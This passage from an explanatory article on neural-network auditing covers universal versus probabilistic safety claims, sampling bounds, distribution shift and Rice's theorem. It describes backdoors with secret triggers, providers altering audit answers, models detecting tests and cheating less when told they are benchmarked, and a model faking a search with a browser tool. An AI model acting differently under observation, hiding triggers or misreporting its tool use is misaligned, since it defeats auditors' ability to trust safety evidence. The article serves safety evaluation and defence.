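# Universal safety claims and distributional guarantees in auditing neural networks

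## Two kinds of claim an audit can make

An audit of a neural network is a check, usually by someone other than the developer, of whether the network behaves as the developer claims. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights, which a training procedure sets by working through examples. Nobody writes the network's behaviour down as rules, so an auditor has no rules to check and can only try to establish a claim about the behaviour. There are two kinds of claim. A universal safety claim is the claim that the network fails on no input in a stated input space. A distributional guarantee is an upper bound on the probability that the network fails on an input drawn from a stated distribution.

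*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, makes much the same distinction between worst-case and probabilistic guarantees. Worst-case guarantees give strong assurance but are hard to obtain for large systems. Probabilistic guarantees are more feasible, but they can miss rare events and depend on assumptions about the inputs that may not hold in practice.

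The word "audit" often covers much more than either claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that third-party auditors assess the leading AI companies by examining their records, hardware and decision-making as well as their models. Most theorems about auditing concern a narrower task, in which an auditor decides whether to certify that one model has one stated property.

### Models, inputs and failure tests

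Mathematically, a model is a function M from an input space X, the set of everything someone could submit to it, to a set of outputs. For a loan classifier, an input is an application and the output is "approve" or "deny". *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model as a function that takes a sequence of C tokens (words or word fragments from a finite vocabulary V) and returns a probability for each possible next token. The input space is V^C, the set of all token sequences of length C. This set is finite, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of 1,000 tokens give 10^5000 possible inputs.

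A failure test is the rule, classifier or human judgement that determines whether a single output counts as misbehaviour. Nazeri and colleagues allow the test to be a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) point out in *BEAVER* that harmfulness has no complete formal definition. Every evaluation therefore has to choose a workable test, and any guarantee holds only relative to that test.

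A failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) computed failure rates for language models under three nested tests. The strict test counted only harmful answers, the medium test added answers in which the model did not refuse, and the broad test also added gibberish. The same 9,000 answers per model therefore gave three failure rates, each at least as high as the one before. An audit report needs to state which test it used along with the rate.

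### The two claims in symbols

Write fail(x) = 1 if the model's output on input x fails the test, and fail(x) = 0 otherwise. The universal safety claim is:

**for every x in X, fail(x) = 0**

Researchers on neural network verification state their problem in terms of a universal claim. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026), for example, defines the problem as deciding whether a property holds for all inputs in a given set. The claim that the property holds contains no probabilities, and a single counterexample refutes it.

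The distributional guarantee is:

**Pr over x drawn from D [ fail(x) = 1 ] ≤ ε, with confidence 1 − δ**

D is a probability distribution over X that describes which inputs occur and how often. The number ε is the failure rate the auditor is prepared to vouch for. Its practical meaning depends on the number of queries, since the expected number of failures is the failure rate times that number. At a rate of one in a million, a billion queries would produce about a thousand failures.

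The number δ is a property of the audit, not of the model. The auditor normally sees only a sample of inputs, which may be unrepresentative. If δ is 0.05, an auditor who ran the procedure on a model whose true failure rate exceeded ε would wrongly pass it at most 5% of the time. Statisticians call such a result "probably approximately correct", or PAC, where δ corresponds to "probably" and ε to "approximately". (The letters vary between papers. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems under regulation, uses δ for the tolerated failure rate.) Random sampling from D is enough to produce a bound of this kind.

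If the universal claim is true, the failure rate is zero under every distribution on X. Inferring the universal claim from a bound ε on the failure rate requires ε to be smaller than the probability of the least likely input, which is too small to be useful for any realistic input space. *ProCerDCL* (2026) presents a method for checking that a compiler's optimised version of a network agrees with the original. The paper states that a positive verdict bounds the probability of disagreement under one specified distribution, which allows rare violations and does not imply worst-case robustness.

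### A loan classifier that passes its test

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The classifier approves or denies each loan based on the customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank tests it on applications that the trainer never saw, comparing its answers with the correct ones. Those applications come from the same distribution as the bank's future customers, so a good score is evidence that the classifier will be accurate for them. The trainer would find it hard to lie about the classifier's accuracy.

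The same classifier may still approve every application that contains a particular slight change, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount, whatever the applicant's income. Ordinary customers almost never make this change by accident, and the held-out applications will almost certainly not contain it. The bank's distributional guarantee therefore holds even though the universal claim is false. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the trainer could sell the change to people who want loans.

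A toy version shows how far apart the two claims can be. Let the input be a string of 128 bits, and let the model answer correctly on every string except one, called s, which it wrongly approves. There are 2^128 strings, or about 3.4 × 10^38. If D is the uniform distribution, the failure rate is

2^−128 ≈ 2.9 × 10^−39.

An auditor who submits a trillion random strings has about three chances in 10^27 of hitting s. Any ε an auditor would use in practice is therefore a correct bound on the failure rate for random strings, but the universal claim is still false. If someone who knows s submits it, the inputs come from a distribution with all its weight on s, and the failure rate is 1 even though the model hasn't changed.

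### What the universal claim needs in place of a distribution

The universal claim does not depend on D, so nobody has to predict who will use the model or how. But it needs a closed definition of X, meaning a rule that determines, for any conceivable input, whether the claim covers it. "All loan applications" is too vague to be such a rule, but "all records with these five fields, each within these lengths and ranges" is precise enough. If the bank later adds a free-text field, the old certificate does not cover the new records.

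A deployed AI system's output depends on more than the prompt. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists system prompts, filters, retrieval sources, tool access and memory among the settings that can change a system's behaviour while the underlying model stays the same. A universal claim about the system has to state which value or values of each setting it covers.

Even the hardware can affect a network's output, because computers round numbers and the result can depend on the order of operations. For example, in one standard format and rounding mode, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 comes out as 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 comes out as 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a network's behaviour can depend on such details of its environment. The verifiers they tested analysed the idealised network and failed to bound the behaviour of the deployed one. A claim therefore needs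 as much care in defining the model M as in defining the inputs, and M has to be the function that actually runs.

### Claims in between

Much practical work aims at something weaker than the universal claim and more specific than an average over D. The best-studied example is local robustness, which Szász and colleagues state for a fixed input x* and a small distance r:

**for every x within distance r of x\*, the model gives x the same label as x\***

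This is a universal claim over a very small input space. For the bank, it would mean that no slight change to one particular customer's application alters the decision. In the 128-bit toy, 349,633 strings differ from a given starting string in at most three places, and an auditor can try them all. The result covers only those strings. If the auditor picks the starting string at random, the chance that s is among them is about one in 10^33.

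The local claim also has a probabilistic version. The method that Levy and Perl build on estimates how likely a random small change to one input is to cause a wrong answer. The resulting claim is weaker than local robustness, for the same reason that the distributional guarantee is weaker than the universal claim.

Language models call for another intermediate claim, because they usually choose each token at random and can answer the same prompt differently each time. An auditor then has two sources of chance to keep apart: which prompt arrives, and which answer the model gives to it. Nazeri and colleagues fix the prompt and bound the probability of a harmful answer:

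**for this prompt x, Pr over the model's answers [ the answer fails ] ≤ p**

Random answers also make the strict universal claim almost impossible to satisfy. The last step of a standard language model gives every token some positive probability, so under plain sampling every possible answer has some chance of appearing. If one possible answer would fail the test, the claim "no answer ever fails" is false for every prompt. A usable universal claim for such a model must instead say that, for every prompt in X, the probability of a failing answer is at most some threshold p. This is still far stronger than a distributional guarantee. A model that always fails on one prompt in a million, and never on the others, has an average failure rate of 10^−6 and a worst-prompt failure rate of 1.

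Methods for the single-prompt claim differ in how much they prove. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sample answers from a deliberately unsafe variant of the model and reweight them. They can estimate failure probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, but without a guarantee. Instead of sampling, Wadhwa and colleagues explore the possible answers in order of probability and add up the probability of those that pass and those that fail. The total probability of the unexplored answers is the gap between a lower and an upper bound. The bounds are certain, but only for that prompt, that failure test and answers up to a maximum length, which was 16 or 32 tokens in their experiments.

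Wadhwa and colleagues then extended their single-prompt results to a distribution of adversarial prompts by sampling 300 prompts from it per task. In a test of privacy leaks on five models, they found with 95% confidence that, for each model, at least 42% of the prompts in the distribution had more than a 10% chance of making it reveal a leaked email address. This lower bound on failure can show that a model is unsafe, but a certificate of safety needs an upper bound.

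### What the auditor can see, and what a verdict is worth

An auditor with black-box access can only submit inputs and read outputs. An auditor with white-box access has the full description of the model, including its weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) also describes intermediate "grey-box" access, such as access to token probabilities, and "outside-the-box" access to training data, code and documentation. The paper argues that black-box testing is unreliable for finding failures that ordinary test sets miss, because the auditor has to guess which inputs to try.

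Customers who buy a model may be in either position. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes a company with no machine-learning experts that hands over its data and tests the finished model as a black box. A company that has the expertise but lacks the computing power can specify the design and training procedure, then inspect the weights.

An auditor is sound if it never certifies a model that lacks the certified property, and complete if it certifies every model that has it. Either is trivial to achieve alone, since an auditor who certifies nothing is sound and one who certifies everything is complete. Szász and colleagues note that any search for bad inputs that passes the model when it finds none is also complete, because a model with no bad inputs will always pass. The bank's held-out test, taken as an audit of the universal claim,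 is of this type. It would pass every flawless classifier, but it also passes the one with the hidden alteration, so it is not sound. For a distributional guarantee, soundness allows the auditor to certify wrongly with probability at most δ.

### Why the trainer's honesty matters

The hidden alteration in the loan example is a backdoor, a planted change that makes a model behave differently on certain inputs. Whoever holds a secret key can produce these inputs at will. A trigger is an input, or a feature of an input, that activates the backdoor. An honest model is one that the agreed training procedure produced without tampering.

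A model without a backdoor can still fail, because small changes to an input often fool ordinary classifiers, and anyone who looks for such changes may find them. Goldwasser and colleagues stress that using a backdoor, by contrast, requires the key. In their definition, the key-holder can take an ordinary input and find a nearby one that flips the model's answer. The toy model had a single bad string, but a backdoored model can have one close to every customer's application and still look accurate, because the altered applications make up a vanishing share of D.

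If the bank trusts its trainer, it mainly needs to know how often the classifier makes mistakes on real customers, and a distributional guarantee is enough. Levy and Perl design their certificate for this case. They treat failures as random events, as aviation practice does, and exclude malicious attacks. If the trainer is dishonest, the guarantee can be true but of little use, because the people who bought the alteration do not draw their applications from D. The bank then needs to know whether any bad input exists, so it must return to the universal claim or rely on evidence about how the trainer made the model.

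A dishonest provider can also interfere with the audit itself. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) examined black-box fairness audits in which the provider answers the auditor's queries, and found that changing a few answers may be enough to hide unfairness. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance. Audits at the two lower levels, the first of which relies on black-box access, can catch honest errors but are less likely to catch fraud. The two upper levels aim to address deliberate deception and start from white-box access. But Goldwasser and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some backdoors escape every efficient auditor, even one who can read all the weights.

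## What sampling can and cannot certify

The simplest way to support a distributional guarantee is to draw inputs at random from D, run the model on each one and count the failures. The auditor needs no access to the weights and no theory of how the network works. The number of samples determines how small a failure rate the auditor can certify.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the model's true failure rate on D is p. One random input passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent inputs all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is greater than ε, this probability is less than (1 − ε)^n. An auditor who certifies "the failure rate is at most ε" only after n clean samples will therefore wrongly pass a worse model with probability at most δ, provided that

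**(1 − ε)^n ≤ δ**

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − ε)). For small ε, −ln(1 − ε) is almost exactly ε, so

**n ≈ ln(1/δ)/ε, or equivalently ε ≈ ln(1/δ)/n**

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so n samples with no failures support a failure rate of at most 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A bound of one in a million takes about 3 million samples with no failures.

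| Failure rate to certify (ε) | Clean samples for 95% confidence | For 99% | For 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 69,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 6.9 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion | 6.9 billion |

Certifying a smaller failure rate increases the required sample size much more than raising the confidence level does. Cutting δ from 5% to 0.1% little more than doubles the sample, while cutting ε by a factor of ten multiplies it by ten.

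A better analysis of the same samples would not help. An auditor who always passes a flawless model must pass any model that produces n clean results, because those results could have come from a flawless model. A model with a failure rate just above ε also produces n clean results with probability close to (1 − ε)^n. If that probability exceeds δ, the auditor is not sound.

The 95% is not the probability that this particular model is good enough. To calculate that probability, the auditor would also have to assume, before the test, how common bad models are.

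### When some samples fail

If x of the n samples fail, the auditor can use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. For any candidate failure rate p, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, so the chance of seeing x or fewer failures is

Pr(X ≤ x) = Σ from k = 0 to x of C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n. This chance falls as p rises. The upper bound is the value of p at which it equals δ, because any higher rate would make so few failures too unlikely. With x = 0 the sum reduces to (1 − p)^n, which is the zero-failure bound again.

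The bound is wrong with probability at most δ. For a fixed true rate p, a count is "misleadingly low" if the chance of seeing that count or a lower one is less than δ. The calculated bound falls below p only when the observed count is misleadingly low, and by definition the chance of this is less than δ.

One failure in 3 million samples raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from 1.0 × 10^−6 to about 1.6 × 10^−6, and ten failures raise it to about 5.7 × 10^−6. An auditor who planned to tolerate one failure and still certify a rate of at most one in a million would need about 4.7 million samples.

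The interval can also have a lower limit, the value of p at which the chance of seeing x or more failures is small. Nazeri and colleagues use this two-sided interval and allow an error probability of α/2 at each end. With no failures, their upper limit is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), which is about 3.7/n at 95% confidence instead of 3/n. In one of their experiments, the model gave no harmful answers within a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, and the upper limit was 26.4%. The formula gives that limit for 12 answers, so a small test can find no failures and still not rule out a failure rate of one in four.

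The auditor has to fix n in advance. Nazeri and colleagues plotted the interval as samples accumulated and found that it jumps whenever a harmful answer appears, so someone who chooses when to stop could do so just before a jump. Repeating the whole test causes a similar problem. A model with a failure rate of one in a million has a 5% chance of passing the 3-million-sample test. If its developer can run the test 20 times and report only the best run, the chance rises to 64%. Dividing δ by the number of attempts corrects for this, but for 20 attempts it doubles the sample to about 6 million per attempt.

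### From a failure rate to failures in use

A rate of one in a million sounds low, but a service that handles a million queries a day would expect one failure a day at that rate. The probability of at least one failure on a given day is

1 − (1 − 10^−6)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%.

The expected number of failures per day is 1, but the probability of at least one is 0.63 because some days have several. About 37% of days would have no failures, and about 26% would have two or more. Over a week, the chance of at least one failure is above 99.9%.

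An auditor can also work backwards from the deployment. For a 95% chance that m queries all pass, the failure rate must be about 0.051/m or less. Certifying that rate at 95% confidence takes about 3/(0.051/m), or 58m, clean samples, so the test must be about 58 times as large as the deployment it covers. At a million queries a day, covering one day takes 58 million clean samples, and covering a year takes about 21 billion. Angell and colleagues note that people query language models billions of times a day, so plain sampling cannot certify a failure-free day.

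For the toy model from the previous section, which fails on a single string s out of 2^128, a billion clean random strings would support a bound of 3 × 10^−9. The true rate is thirty orders of magnitude lower, and the chance that any of the billion samples is s is

10^9 × 2^−128 ≈ 2.9 × 10^−30.

The auditor would need about 2.4 × 10^38 samples for an even chance of finding s. This would take more than 10^21 years at a billion samples a second.

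Sampling is also an inefficient way to establish the universal claim. To push the bound below 2^−128, the auditor would need about 10^39 samples without a failure. That is about three times the number of strings, so testing every string once would take fewer tests. Exact methods that count a network's failing inputs avoid sampling, but they face their own computational barriers.

### What the samples have to be like

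The calculations so far assume that the draws are independent, that the failure test is reliable and that deployment inputs follow D. Each assumption can fail without any sign in the final number.

Test prompts are not independent when many of them are near-copies. Suppose 3 million prompts consist of 3,000 templates, each with 1,000 small variations. If the model treats all variations of a template alike, the auditor has only 3,000 independent observations, which support a bound on the failure rate of one in 1,000 rather than one in a million. If the model responds differently to some variations, the supported bound lies somewhere between the two, and the auditor has no simple way to tell where.

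If the failure test misses a share β of failures, whatever their type, the auditor observes a failure rate of (1 − β)p instead of the true rate p. A bound of ε on the observed rate is then a bound of ε/(1 − β) on the true rate, so a test that misses half of all failures doubles the bound. However, auditors can measure β only on examples of failure, and a test that always misses one type of failure gives no guarantee about that type. Angell and colleagues warn that a capable misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that escapes an automated judge.

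False alarms also matter, because a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 will flag about 300 answers in a sample of 3 million from a flawless model. The auditor can send the flagged answers to a more careful reviewer, which is practical for 300 answers but not for 3 million. This review removes false alarms but does not catch failures the judge missed.

### When deployment differs from the test

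The assumption that deployment inputs follow D is the hardest to satisfy, because D comes from past traffic or from an auditor's guess. Let D′ be the distribution of inputs the model receives in deployment, and let F be the set of inputs on which it fails. The audit has shown that D(F), the probability that an input drawn from D lands in F, is at most ε. The question is how large D′(F) can be.

One way to measure the difference between D and D′ is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any single set of inputs. If this distance is η, then the probabilities of F also differ by at most η:

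**D′(F) ≤ D(F) + η ≤ ε + η**

In practice η can easily be much larger than ε. Suppose the bank adds a feature, and 1% of its traffic now consists of a kind of request that never appeared in testing. Then η is 0.01, and the guaranteed limit on the failure rate rises from one in a million to slightly more than one in a hundred. This bound allows for every new request failing, which the test did not rule out.

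A second measure suits cases where familiar inputs become more or less common. If no input is more than κ times as likely under D′ as under D, then adding up the probabilities of the failing inputs gives

**D′(F) = Σ over x in F of D′(x) ≤ κ × Σ over x in F of D(x) ≤ κε**

For example, suppose Portuguese prompts rise from 2% to 20% of traffic while the mix of prompts within each language stays the same. Then κ is 10, and the guarantee weakens from one in a million to one in 100,000. The bound is useless for new kinds of input, because any input with probability zero under D makes κ infinite. If a share η of the new traffic is arbitrary and the rest satisfies the κ condition, the bound becomes κε + η.

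Neither bound helps against an adversary who can find and submit a failing input. In the toy model, changing the input distribution from random strings to s alone gives η = 1 − 2^−128 and κ = 2^128. With the true failure rate of 2^−128 in place of ε, each bound equals exactly 1. Protection against a chosen input requires another method, such as a detector that learns to recognise triggers.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI compared forecast rates of misbehaviour with the rates in real deployments. They took recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, regenerated the next response with an unreleased model, and used graders to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they applied the same graders to real traffic. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst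 forecast was for a behaviour in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, 21 times lower than the actual rate of 35.2.

When the team separated the sources of error, they found that the largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as the tools and the sampling software, rather than from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. User behaviour also changes. For the median category, misbehaviour rates varied more within a single deployment than between one model and the next, although changes to system prompts during the deployments may explain part of this. An auditor who treats last month's traffic as D should therefore expect some drift even if the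 model stays the same.

These results are forecasts, not guarantees, because the method puts no upper limit on the error for the next model. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it is unlikely to appear.

### Models that recognise tests

A language model may be able to tell a test from real use and behave differently. Because the model can only react to something in its input, such as an exam-style question or an implausible tool response, the test inputs must contain cues that real inputs lack. This breaks the assumption that deployment inputs follow the test distribution D.

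Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They showed each model transcripts of both and asked which was which. The score was the AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Among each developer's closed models, the newest scored highest. The benchmark measures only whether models can recognise tests when asked, not whether they do so unprompted or change their behaviour as a result.

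Williams and colleagues ran a similar check with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. It classified between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of transcripts from real use. The set of transcripts it labels as tests therefore differs in probability by at least 93 percentage points between the two distributions. A single model produced both sets of transcripts, so the difference must come from the inputs and the surrounding environment. For such a test suite, η is at least 0.93, which makes the bound ε + η practically worthless.

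In the simulated deployments the detector's rate was 5.12%, very close to the real figure. This is encouraging but does not prove that η is small, because another detector might find cues that this one missed. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can still reveal that a setting is artificial. Williams and colleagues tried to remove these inconsistencies by giving the tool simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, past tool calls and read-only network access. A GPT-5.4 judge, asked to tell real continuations from simulated ones, mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all these aids, up from 11.6% without them.

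A large η means only that the failure rate could change. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. The intuitive worry is that models behave better when tested. In the forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports an experiment on this, describing the results as very tentative. When a line was added to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark, the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. If the effect is real, a test that included this line would understate Fable 5.2's cheating on this task by a factor of about five.

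An OpenAI study found the opposite. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar cases from real coding sessions. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In 57.0–83.7% of test cases and 4.6–23.5% of real ones, the models stated in their reasoning that they were being tested. They respected the warning in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly inferred the test's purpose, but in only 22.8% of those where they thought it tested resistance to malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the test and real cases were only approximately matched.

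*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. Developers do not always measure this effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an Anthropic audit in which a judge linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts. Anthropic's report gives little or no indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe.

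Test cues can raise or lower a model's failure rate, and the effect varies between models, so an auditor cannot correct for it with a fixed factor. Drawing more samples from the same test doesn't help. If a model fails only when test cues are absent, a billion test samples without a failure give a tight bound on its failure rate in testing but no information about its failure rate in use.

### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

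When failures are too rare for plain sampling, researchers use methods that search for them more actively. Whether such a method applies depends on where the randomness comes from. For a model that samples its answers, let r(x) be the probability that its answer to prompt x fails. The overall failure rate is the average of r(x) over prompts drawn from D. Sampling one answer to each freshly drawn prompt validly tests that average but reveals almost nothing about r(x) for any particular prompt.

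Many evaluations also use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. This removes the randomness of the answers and can hide failures. Angell and colleagues gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, without any tricks to bypass the models' safeguards. They compared one greedy answer per request with 10,000 sampled answers by counting the requests for which an automated judge found at least one harmful answer.

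| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B in the second column is the share of requests for which the judge flagged at least one of 10,000 answers, not the share of answers that were harmful. A request with r(x) = 10^−4 has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 10,000. The measure is equally sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000, it would flag 63% of requests even if no answer were harmful. Its false-alarm rate can't be that high on every model, because it flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B. If the judge errs equally often on all five models, false alarms can account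 for at most 17.9% of requests on each, and most of the rise for Llama-3.1-8B is real.

To estimate r(x) without 10,000 answers per request, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. Let p(y) be the probability that the target model gives answer y to the prompt, and q(y) the probability that a less safe variant gives the same answer. Write h(y) = 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. Then

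r(x) = Σ over y of p(y) h(y) = Σ over y of q(y) × [p(y)/q(y)] × h(y)

The right-hand side is an average over answers from the variant, with each harmful answer weighted by p(y)/q(y). The auditor can therefore sample from the variant, where harmful answers are common, and use the weights to correct for their higher frequency. The variant must give some probability to every answer that the target can give.

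Suppose the target gives a harmful answer with probability 10^−4, the variant does so with probability 0.1, and every harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely under the variant. In 500 answers from the target, the auditor would most likely see no harmful ones. Another 500 from the variant would include about 50 harmful answers, each with weight 1/1,000, so the estimate would be 50 × 0.001/500 = 10^−4, with a typical error of about 13%.

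Real answers have different weights, so the choice of variant matters. Angell and colleagues make the variant by shifting the target model's internal activations so that it refuses less often. They keep it close to the target by blending the two models' token probabilities, or by switching back to the target after the first few tokens. They use 10% of the requests to search for the settings that should give the most stable estimates. The method requires access to the model's weights, but across the experiments it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. On most requests, estimates from 1,000 weighted samples agreed with those from 10,000 plain ones.

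The result is an estimate, not a bound. It is correct on average over many runs, but in any single run it may be far too low. Suppose the target in the example also gives another kind of harmful answer with probability 10^−3, and the variant gives it with probability only 10^−5. A run of 500 samples from the variant has a 99.5% chance of missing it. The estimate then stays near 10^−4 although the true value is 1.1 × 10^−3, and nothing in the sample reveals the error. In the rare run that includes such an answer, its weight of 100 raises the estimate to about 0.2.

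Comparison with plain sampling cannot show whether the estimates are accurate for the rarest failures. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 samples give a 95% interval from about 4.8 × 10^−4 to 1.8 × 10^−3, so even at a rate of one in 1,000, the reference value is uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction. The comparison also left out requests for which 10,000 plain samples produced no harmful answer. Some of the published estimates are as low as 5 × 10^−12, and there are no direct measurements to compare them with.

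### Lower bounds that can refute a claim

Nazeri and colleagues also fix the prompt, but they prove their result. They treat the possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds one token. The model provides the exact probability of each token, and the product of these probabilities along a path is the probability of reaching that point in the tree. Under their failure test, an answer that becomes harmful stays harmful whatever follows, so when the search reaches a harmful partial answer, it can count the whole probability of that branch and stop exploring it.

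The full tree is far too large to search, but the harmful branches found so far always add up to a lower bound:

**sum of the probabilities of the harmful branches found ≤ r(x)**

The search uses the model's internal activations to predict which branches are likely to turn harmful. A bad prediction wastes time but cannot make the bound wrong, and further searching can only raise the bound.

In one experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, a budget of 1,000 generated tokens gave a lower bound of 4.25 × 10^−7 on the probability that an answer names one of three forbidden substances. Plain sampling with the same budget found no such answer, and its 95% interval for that probability ran from 0 to 0.052. With Phi-4 and a similar prompt, the lower bound was 2.27 × 10^−14.

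The Llama result disproves any claim that r(x) is below 4 × 10^−7 for this prompt. It also shows that the model can produce a forbidden answer even when sampling is limited to the ten most probable tokens at each step. But it cannot certify that the prompt is safe, because the true probability could be 10^−6 or 5%, and both values fit the lower bound and the sampling interval. A low lower bound isn't reassuring, because the search may have missed other forbidden answers. To get an upper bound, the auditor would also have to add up the probabilities of the branches known to be safe, as Wadhwa and colleagues did for short answers.

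### Rare prompts

A result for one prompt may not carry over to another with the same meaning. Angell and colleagues had a language model rewrite 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safeguards. For one request, their estimate of Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer rose from 9.3 × 10^−7 to 0.19 with the most harmful rewrite.

They then asked how bad the worst prompt in a deployment might be. If F(τ) is the share of prompts in D with r(x) ≤ τ, the chance that at least one of n independent prompts exceeds τ is

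1 − F(τ)^n

An estimate of F from 30% of the rewritten requests predicted the worst cases among the other 70% reasonably well. The split was random, so both parts came from the same distribution. In deployment, this forecast would depend on the same assumption about D as a plain sampling bound, and it would also be affected by the error in each estimate of r(x).

Other research removes the randomness of the answers and studies only rare prompts. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared methods for estimating how often a random input makes a model choose a particular next token under greedy decoding. They tested the methods on small language models of one, two and four layers, using eight input distributions and target tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. The reference values came from an earlier benchmark, for which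 each model was run on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs.

Two of the methods apply importance sampling to the inputs. They search for input tokens that trigger the target, then correct the estimate for the search. For the rarest targets, they often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of zero. This zero does not bound the failure rate, because the search may have missed the region where failures occur. It is therefore much weaker evidence than finding no failures in n independent draws from D, which supports an upper bound of 3/n.

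Another method works with the network's activations just before the output. It splits each observed activation into two components and recombines components from different inputs, so that n observations yield n² artificial ones. This avoids estimates of zero, but it treats the components as independent when they may not be. In the experiments it tended to overestimate probabilities, most of all for the rarest events.

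Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. It starts with a population of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, generates new ones near them, and repeats with a stricter threshold. The estimate is the product of the fractions that survive each step. For example, nine steps that each keep one in ten would give 10^−9. The new activations come from a fitted statistical model rather than real inputs, so any mismatch between the two carries over into the estimate. The method showed less overall bias than recombination, but its errors varied more from token to token.

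The best method depended on how Parulekar and Liu scored the errors. Their own method did better or about equally well when overestimates and underestimates counted alike, and recombination did better when underestimates carried a much heavier penalty. The reference values for the rarest events are also uncertain. An event with probability 10^−9 should occur about four times in 2^32 samples, and four occurrences give a 95% interval from about 2.5 × 10^−10 to 2.4 × 10^−9. An auditor worried about missed failures might still prefer the method that tends to overestimate, but its estimates are not upper bounds, because nothing limits how far it could underestimate on a different model or input distribution.

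## What Rice's theorem says about auditing

Random sampling treats a model as a black box. An auditor who has the full program could instead try to settle the universal claim by analysing the code. Rice's theorem, proved in 1953, limits what any such analysis can achieve. It concerns programs with no fixed limit on running time or memory, so its relevance to a neural network depends on how people deploy the network.

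### The theorem

A semantic property is a property of what a program computes, whatever the code that computes it. "Never approves an application with a negative income" is semantic, because two programs that always give the same answers either both have the property or both lack it. "Contains fewer than 1,000 instructions" is not. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. It is decidable if a single procedure can take any program, always stop, and always answer correctly whether the program has the property. Rice's theorem is:

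**no non-trivial semantic property of programs is decidable**

In *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, Rice (1953) proved this for the sets of numbers that programs can list. Textbooks now usually state it for the functions that programs compute. Rice added that special methods will still exist for particular functions.

The theorem means that no auditor who reaches a verdict on every program can be both sound and complete for such a property, even with white-box access and unlimited computing time.

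### A program that is safe only if another never stops

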